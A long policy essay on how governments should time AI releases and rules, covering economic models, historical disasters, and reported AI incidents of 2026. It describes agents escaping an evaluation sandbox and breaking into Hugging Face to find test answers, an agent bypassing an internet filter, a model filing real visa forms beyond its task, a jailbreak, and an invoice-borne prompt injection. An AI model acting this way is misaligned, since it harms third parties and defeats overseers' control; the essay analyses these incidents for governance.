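Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, model an economy whose sectors can switch one by one from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The damage also grows with the technology's capability. For example, a better language model can produce better disinformation.

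People learn about the risk of disaster simply by waiting. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever come and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, the odds *μ*/(1 − *μ*) shrink by a factor of e^(−*λt*) over *t* disaster-free years. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*, where *η* is the chance that it can't switch back and *K* is the loss from then on if it can't.

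In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

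A better technology can warrant slower adoption, because faster growth also means faster-growing damage and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little. Some sectors should still switch sooner. By the paper's formula, the first sector should switch after about nine years in the fast-growth case and 18 in the slow one, even though the last sector switches later under fast growth. The slowdown also depends on large damage. Among sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption.

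Unregulated companies would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a use that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring AI use for a set time in the sectors with the greatest potential harm can improve on leaving companies alone. Unlike a harm trigger, such a bar applies before anyone is hurt.

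Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions the assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning" because people can discover harm without using the technology. In Gans's own two-period model, people learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

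Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Solving Gans's payoff equations with these numbers gives the best first-period adoption in each case:

| Probability of harm | Nobody can learn | People learn by use and can reverse adoption | People learn by use and can't reverse adoption |
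|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |

(The closed-form solutions printed in his January 2024 manuscript don't quite follow from its payoff equations, so these figures come from the equations.)

If there is a 26% chance that AI is unsafe, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.04 in the first period. If people can reverse adoption, that loss is worth accepting, because there is a 74% chance of learning that AI is safe and then getting its full benefit. This is a precise version of the argument for releasing a system and waiting to see what happens. If people can't reverse adoption, the best policy is partial adoption, because they would learn whether AI is safe too late to act on it under full adoption and would learn nothing if they didn't adopt it at all.

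The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans opposes a pause but calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Neither model supports wide release when adoption is hard to reverse and the possible damage is large.

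The right assumption depends on the harm. Nobody could learn in a laboratory how pupils' study habits will change over several years of using chatbots, because teachers and pupils will adapt to each other. Gans makes this point about education and social media. Forgers will also adapt to the agent service, so its provider has to learn partly from real payments. The provider can reverse the release fairly easily, so Gans's model fits this case well.

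AI help with making a pathogen is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Imperfect tests can still reveal something about an AI system's biological knowledge without releasing it, whereas learning from its use would mean learning from an attack. In Gans's model, a planner who discovers harm after the first period can still prevent it in the second, but once a pandemic has started, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

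Both models omit a lot, including any aversion to risk, and their results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting its conclusions. The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, not recommended timetables.

### Early rules can be hard to undo too

Economists who study climate policy noticed long ago that caution can also be irreversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, quote Charles Kolstad's example of a society that can't recover its investment in pollution control after learning that the pollution does little damage. Similarly, a company that has built a compliance department and redesigned its products to meet a rule can't get its money back if a legislature later decides that the rule was unnecessary.

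Large companies may oppose loosening a strict rule once they have paid to comply with it, because the rule can protect them from new competitors. They may defend it as firmly as the Ethyl Corporation defended leaded gasoline. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interest groups can misuse precaution for protectionism.

An early rule can also lock in the wrong standard, as SB 1047 might have done with its $100 million threshold for training costs. Three months after Newsom vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed close to the best American models, and reported that its final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but it suggests that a cost threshold could soon have missed capable models.

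Early limits also mean losing benefits, some of them permanently. A patient who dies while regulators consider a medical system can't benefit when they approve it. Even the prospect of legal trouble may discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. That finding is a reason for caution about liability after harm as much as about early limits. However, using another model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability usually works better than restrictions imposed beforehand.

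The two-period example can include a limit that is hard to lift. Suppose that, with probability *r*, the provider has to keep a safe system limited in the second period, earning 4 instead of 10. Limited release is then worth 12 − 4.8*r*, and wide release is better if *q* is below 0.3 + 0.24*r*. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.42. The case for caution is therefore weaker when an early rule might never be lifted, but with these numbers limited release is still better if withdrawal is likely to fail.

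An early AI rule is also easier to reverse in practice than the publication of a model's weights. Legislators can loosen a rule when companies complain about it, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk duties before they had started to apply. They can also give a rule an expiry date. Once weights are published, the developer has no reliable way to make everyone who copied them stop using them.

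### When irreversibility does not favour caution

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can justify either more or less activity now. Which it justifies depends on how the value of a little more activity today changes with people's beliefs. Better information justifies doing less now if a graph of that value against beliefs curves downwards (is concave), and doing more if the graph curves upwards.

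Gollier and colleagues applied this to a product that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on people's total consumption. Expecting better science has two opposing effects. People who know they can adjust later worry less and consume more today. But they also know that good news would later lead them to consume a lot, which exposes them to more risk and gives them a reason to consume less now.

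In the main cases studied, caution is the better choice only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For one standard family of preferences, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well not hold.

In one simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, better information reduced early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the product from the environment. With a coefficient of 2, the effects opposed each other, and more information sometimes increased early consumption despite the irreversibility. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that the usual advice to be more cautious has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

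In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the exceptions are rarer. They say some conditions that economists had treated as necessary for caution are only sufficient, so caution can be right even when those conditions fail. One exception they accept is when people care more about keeping their benefits steady over time than about the total, so giving up benefits now for more later isn't worth it to them.

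The dispute is mainly about choices of degree, such as how much of a pollutant to emit. Narain and colleagues note that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had already established the case for delaying all-or-nothing choices when people can learn by waiting. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, while opening the agent service to another thousand businesses is a choice of degree, and the provider can reverse most of it.

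A larger commitment now sometimes leaves more choice later. A factory that can't easily replace machines with workers has more choice about its future output if it buys more machines now. A country that keeps its own AI models under tight limits could likewise lose flexibility if its businesses adopt a foreign model with published weights, because there would be no provider its regulators could order to switch it off.

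## Do incidents actually lead to tighter rules?

Under the rule for the agent service, a third confirmed harm takes the service off the market even if no politician knows about the harm. The laws of the EU, California and New York don't work that way, so people who advise waiting for harm usually rely on a legislature, a regulator or the company to notice it and then choose a fitting limit.

Sometimes they do. American drug law became much stricter after two disasters, though in both cases reformers already had a bill before Congress. Within weeks, the AI incidents of 2026 changed how companies worked, but by early December they had led to very little binding law.

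### Two drug disasters

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and the 1906 food and drug law did not require a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, which made the label false.

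President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. The law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, which would probably have saved the people the elixir killed. But Congress had been arguing over a replacement for the 1906 law since 1933. The deaths led it to revive a stalled bill and add the safety requirement, which earlier drafts had lacked.

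The 1938 law limited the harm from the next disaster. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety. She had still not approved it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States. The unapproved drug still reached Americans, partly because the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

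Congress tightened the law again in October 1962, 87 days after the public learned about Kelsey from a *Washington Post* article. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing drugs on people, which dealt with the loose distribution of tablets. They also had to prove that a new drug worked, which had nothing to do with the disaster, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. That requirement came from hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver had opened in 1959, mainly to investigate prices. Because of thalidomide, he got the votes for much of his bill, but not for his main measure against high prices.

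A rule that misses the cause of a disaster can still be useful. When the FDA applied the new standard to older medicines, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. But such a rule can also hold back new products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, although other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

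### When disasters change rules

Two famous laws are a biased sample because people forget the disasters that changed nothing. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to avoid this problem by comparing many events within categories such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and if the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.

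He found that these events often attract attention, but that they lead to new policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use that attention. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over liability for spills. No comparable group of experts and campaigners pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage, and Congress mostly responded to hurricanes with relief money.

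*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) presents ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds that governments' responses ranged from gestures that concealed inaction to reorganised agencies and stricter standards. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the US government split up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, but Congress passed no major safety law. The government did not issue detailed rules on controlling wells until 2016, and the next administration relaxed some of them in 2019.

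Sometimes the response to an incident addresses the wrong cause. When TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, many suspected a bomb, and within three months Congress passed new airport security measures. Investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit, but the aviation regulator did not require airlines to make tanks less flammable until 2008. *Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert bodies that investigate disasters and propose reforms. Such a body can't stop legislators from acting before it reports, as this case shows, but it will at least keep working on the real cause after the public has lost interest.

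People who work on AI risk often call a serious but limited disaster a "warning shot". An essay in the newsletter The Option Space examines whether warning shots lead to international agreements. It uses the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that major change becomes possible when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood coincide.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to stricter American regulation and a new industry body that inspected plants, but no treaty. Very little radiation had escaped, and the United States seemed able to fix the failures by itself. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radiation across Europe, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had lawyers and nuclear experts,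 and the Soviet Union was already a member.

The Option Space concludes that agreements are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and institutions and solutions are ready. That is plausible, but a few well-known cases can't show which of these conditions matter. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was available, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

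### June 2026: two models suspended without an established harm

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that made federal oversight of frontier models voluntary. Ten days later, his administration took the strictest step of the year. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer.

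Nobody had shown that either model had hurt anyone. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". The company called the jailbreak narrow and said that rival models on the market carried the same risk. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

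The department acted under export-control law, which is meant to prevent foreign access to sensitive technology. No statute specified what kind of jailbreak justified suspending a model, who should verify the finding, or when the suspension should end. Just Security criticised the government for improvising, and noted that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling".

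A government can therefore act within days, before anyone is hurt, even if it has no rule written for the purpose. But a company can't prepare for an unwritten test, and outsiders can't tell whether the government would treat another developer the same way.

### July: the Hugging Face breach

The incident that changed the debate most began on 9 July, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could exploit security flaws. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an agent found an unknown flaw in a server meant to supply only software packages and used it to reach the open internet. Agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

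Hardwareluxx reported that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August, after its own investigation, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the main aim seemed to be working out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

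Companies responded before governments did. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

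More pauses followed in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. By 28 September, OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. The companies imposed all these measures themselves and could decide when to end them.

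The first legislative response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not yet passed. California already had a reporting law, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the breach did not meet the law's threshold. This is unsurprising, since that threshold mostly requires injury.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises controls to keep its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn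 these steps into law "over time".

Two months later, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies added deadlines to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Officials cannot fine a company for missing these dates, though missing them will make it easier to criticise.

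### October: a duty to report without a penalty

The next incident was minor. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

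Anthropic disclosed an AI incident to the State Department on 8 October. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created four days earlier to coordinate AI policy, replied that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

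The statement probably did not create a legal duty. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that the Force is not a regulator and that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents. The accord doesn't require it either. In an interview on 17 October, the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk (2026), reporting on the same interview, said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

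The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during agent training and testing. By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but nothing suggests they will be compulsory.

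The Force also owes the president a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counted from its creation on 4 October, that means 1 February 2027. (Stan counts from the first meeting, which would give the Force until 12 February.)

Meanwhile the administration became less inclined to punish companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to absolve AI companies of responsibility. In October the White House still preferred lawsuits to new rules, though experts quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubted that American law covered agents acting on their own. At the November meeting the Force urged agencies to treat companies more leniently after cyber incidents.

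Accounts differ on which companies the White House task force wanted to give liability relief. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for businesses whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes limits on liability for 12 months to encourage AI developers to report serious incidents.

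Some relief for companies that report is justified because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report can help someone who sues the company. NASA's aviation reporting system protects people who report for a similar reason, but it supplements binding safety rules. If the Force protects companies that report and has no rules to apply afterwards, people will learn from the reports, but companies will face no limits as a result.

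### Europe: existing powers, slow questions

The EU already had a law in place, the AI Act, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU authorities. On 14 October, 97 days after the evaluation began, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

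On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions, this time about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had filed reports but that she still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She had learned of some from the press, and said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

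It is also unclear whether the Act applies to the two companies' incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the Act begins to apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap because it excludes structured testing.

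In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission could eventually fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, it had only asked for information and had not found that either company broke the law.

### How fast and how binding

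| Government measure | Date in 2026 | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | No, it is still a bill |
| White House Accord | 29 September | No |
| Force's statement on disclosure | 9 October | Declared mandatory, but with no stated penalty |
| Federal practices for incidents | 16 October | No |
| EU requests for information | October and November | They rest on a binding law, but restrict nothing |

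The only measure in the table that restricted a model came after a disputed jailbreak. The breach of a real company by hundreds of agents led to a bill that has not passed, a voluntary accord and some questions. In these two cases, the more severe incident led to the milder official response. This may be because of who raised the alarm and which legal power was available, though two cases are too few to be sure.

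Companies were quicker because they could act without anyone's agreement. OpenAI announced its training pause 40 days after the evaluation began, while the accord came after 82 days. But companies can only respond to incidents they know about, and CNA notes that they often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Pausing also puts them at a disadvantage if their rivals carry on. Anthropic nevertheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

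American states have gone further than Congress. Tam, in *United States*, lists California's reporting law, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. Incidents don't explain all of this, since California and New York passed their laws in 2025. In October 2026 California also enacted a system for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The breach may have helped it pass, but the idea was probably older, because California legislators normally introduce their bills by February.

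These three American episodes don't show that governments ignore harm from AI, because nobody was known to have died or been injured in them. A rule that tightens only after harm would probably not have tightened either. Under the rule for the agent service, the jailbreak and the visa applications would not count, and the breach would count only if the cleanup had cost Hugging Face more than $10,000. The drug laws passed quickly after many people, mostly children, had suffered visible injuries. Legislators might move as quickly after a comparable AI disaster, but there is no evidence from 2026 either way.

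### Do small incidents build political will?

If minor failures make legislators act before a major one, waiting is less dangerous than it looks. Hoefer argues that people can dismiss one strange event as a fluke, but that several reveal patterns. Nuclear power offers some support. American companies founded an industry body after Three Mile Island, and it became the model for an international one after Chernobyl, so a small accident helped prepare the response to a larger one.

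American politics has also moved toward regulation. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches could attract very large majorities. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block models that independent tests found unsafe.

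But it is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. Wiblin estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue in the Democrats' November victory, and many voters object to AI for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. By Wiblin's count, a bill that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

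The opposite worry is that people get used to small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. Engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Each safe return made them more willing to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger*. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

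Cars had been killing people since the late nineteenth century, but for decades American safety policy concentrated on better roads, careful drivers and traffic rules. Regulators who blamed bad drivers had little reason to examine the design of cars. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the approach changed only in the late 1960s, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Manufacturers then had to design cars that protected people in a crash. Lupo adds that arguments over blame can hide the way technology, people and organisations combine to cause an accident.

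The AI record shows hints of normalisation too. The administration suspended two models over a jailbreak in June, and by November it was discussing relief from liability. Between July and September, however, companies became more willing to pause, the reverse of what Vaughan saw at NASA. Outsiders were watching these companies closely, whereas NASA's engineers had mostly judged the seals among themselves. Publicity may keep a run of small failures from becoming routine.

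The third possibility is that incidents do lead to rules, but the rules are designed for the last incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, worry that the alarm over OpenAI's breach has drawn attention away from agents built on freely available models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. No frontier developer would be running that worm, so requiring frontier developers to report their own failures might never reveal it.

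The federal practices have a similar slant. They are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, because the summer's failures occurred there. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they also don't treat hostile instructions from outside as the primary cause of a "control incident". If a forger hid a command in an invoice and the wholesaler's agent obeyed it, the loss would fall largely outside the definition. That exclusion makes sense for studying agents that misbehave unprompted, but would be a serious omission in a rule meant to protect customers.

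The small incidents of 2026 seem to have built much more support for reporting, which is cheap and fairly uncontroversial, than for limits on what companies may release. They have made such limits somewhat more likely in the future by adding evidence and draft laws, but no one can count on a larger effect until a legislature passes a limit.

### Preparing for a crisis before it comes

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now. They assume that a crisis may have to come before such rules, and say a disaster could break the deadlock because inaction would suddenly be worse than cooperation. They draw on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks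 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

In their view, crises "frequently produce governance of some kind", but its quality has not been reliably good and depends on what people prepared beforehand. They recommend draft treaties that governments can adopt at short notice, AI safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies, tested methods for shutting models down, and national decision-making powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions".

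The report deals with international crises, and three chosen cases can't prove its thesis. But it was written before the summer of 2026, and the American response that June closely fits its warning. The Commerce Department could suspend a model but had no agreed test for when to do so. The European experience suggests that preparation has to be quite specific. The Commission had a law, an AI office and a reporting requirement for companies, and it still spent the autumn finding out how many incidents had occurred and whether the law covered them.

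Writing the trigger in advance would have settled some of those questions while nobody was under pressure. The drafters would have had to say whether a failure during testing counts, who verifies it, what limit follows and how the limit ends. They could still have chosen the wrong events, as legislators did after TWA Flight 800, and a government that disliked the result could have rewritten the rule. But a company that wanted to keep its model on sale would have known which failures to prevent.

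## How can the harm of the first failure be reduced?

A trigger written in advance settles what the provider must do after the wholesaler loses its $200,000, but it doesn't reduce the loss or repay the wholesaler. To reduce the loss, drafters need measures that apply before release, triggers that respond to warning signs before harm is confirmed, and a faster response.

### Limiting what one failure can cost

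In July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, outdated code on the eighth server began placing unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In a 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, found that the firm had no adequate control to stop its orders once the money at risk passed a set limit.

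An exposure cap can restrict the number of users, the system's powers or the money at risk. The agent service already has a weak one, the $250,000 cap on each payment. A daily limit for each customer is stronger because it caps the total loss at the number of customers times the daily limit times the number of days before someone stops the agent. With 1,000 businesses and a daily limit of $5,000, the worst possible loss is $10 million if someone stops the agent after two days. If nobody notices for three weeks, or 15 working days, it is $75 million.

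Limits on powers follow an old rule of computer security called least privilege. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends giving an agent access only to what its task requires. (The NSA is the American signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) Where possible, the agent should reach the internet only through a monitored gateway that allows a short list of destinations. The agent service could also pay known suppliers by itself but ask a person before paying a new bank account, since a forger usually needs the money sent to one.

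Approvals take staff time and protect customers only while staff read what they approve. After months of correct payments, many clerks will approve new ones without checking. A cap on users also slows the discovery of rare faults. If 1,000 businesses make a combined 10,000 payments a week, a fault that affects one payment in a million will appear about once every two years.

Caps work best when harm is proportional to use. They do little against a model that can help make a pathogen, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. An agent can also break out of its limits, as OpenAI's did in July. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

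### Withdrawing the system or restoring an earlier version

Knight Capital's engineers made the damage worse when they tried to undo it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which triggered the same outdated code on those servers too. Nobody had tested this rollback under these conditions.

OpenAI managed a similar reversal better in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th, which took about a day. It could do this because it ran every copy of the model and still had the old version. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the company had relied on good test scores and a favourable trial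 with users.

For the agent service, the provider would have to keep an earlier version ready and practise switching customers to it. Customers would need a way to pay bills by hand in the meantime. Keeping an old version costs money, and the old version may have security holes that the new one fixed.

Customers and banks should also be able to cut the agent off if the provider can't. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga suggests giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, which the business can revoke. Mitiga sells security services, so he has an interest in the advice, but such credentials would help with an agent that kept running after its provider tried to stop it.

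Rolling back a software update doesn't always undo the damage it caused. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

### Insurance and bonds

Exposure caps limit the loss, but somebody still has to pay it. A legislature can require the provider to buy insurance, or to post a bond, which is money set aside in advance for victims. Both protect a customer if the provider goes bankrupt. Insurance can also make the provider more careful, because an insurer that inspects the provider's safeguards can charge less if they are better. Without inspections, insurance may make the provider less careful, since it has less of its own money to lose.

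Compulsory coverage for accidents can reach billions of dollars, as it does in American nuclear power. Each reactor's operator must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so Congress would have to decide how to compensate anyone still unpaid.

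Insurers find AI harder to price because they have little loss history. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. A bond doesn't need a willing insurer, but it ties up money. If the agent's provider needs $10 million of cover, insurance at 2% would cost $200,000 a year, while a $10 million bond would cost $800,000 if the provider could otherwise earn 8% on the money. (Both rates are invented.)

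Ordinary liability insurance also pays only once somebody has established who is liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's reliance on lawsuits to cause disputes over who pays. A drafter could spare victims the wait by having the bond pay the wholesaler as soon as the regulator confirmed the loss. The provider and the developer of the underlying model could argue about their shares afterwards.

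### Triggers that act before harm

Three designs from other fields replace confirmed harm with an earlier sign.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. Officials don't have to judge how serious the case is. A fixed list misses anything new, so for other events they ask whether the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

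For the agent service, a similar list could include an agent entering a computer system without permission, sending customer records to a stranger, or continuing to run after someone revokes its access. One confirmed case would be enough to require a report. The drawback is that some reported events will turn out to be trivial.

Under international aviation rules, governments investigate "serious incidents" involving large aircraft, meaning those in which an accident was highly probable, even if nobody was hurt. In February 2023 a FedEx cargo plane landing in fog at Austin, Texas, came within 200 feet of a Southwest airliner taking off from the same runway. Investigators found that the controller had misjudged the gap between the aircraft and that the airport had no system for tracking them on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration has since installed one.

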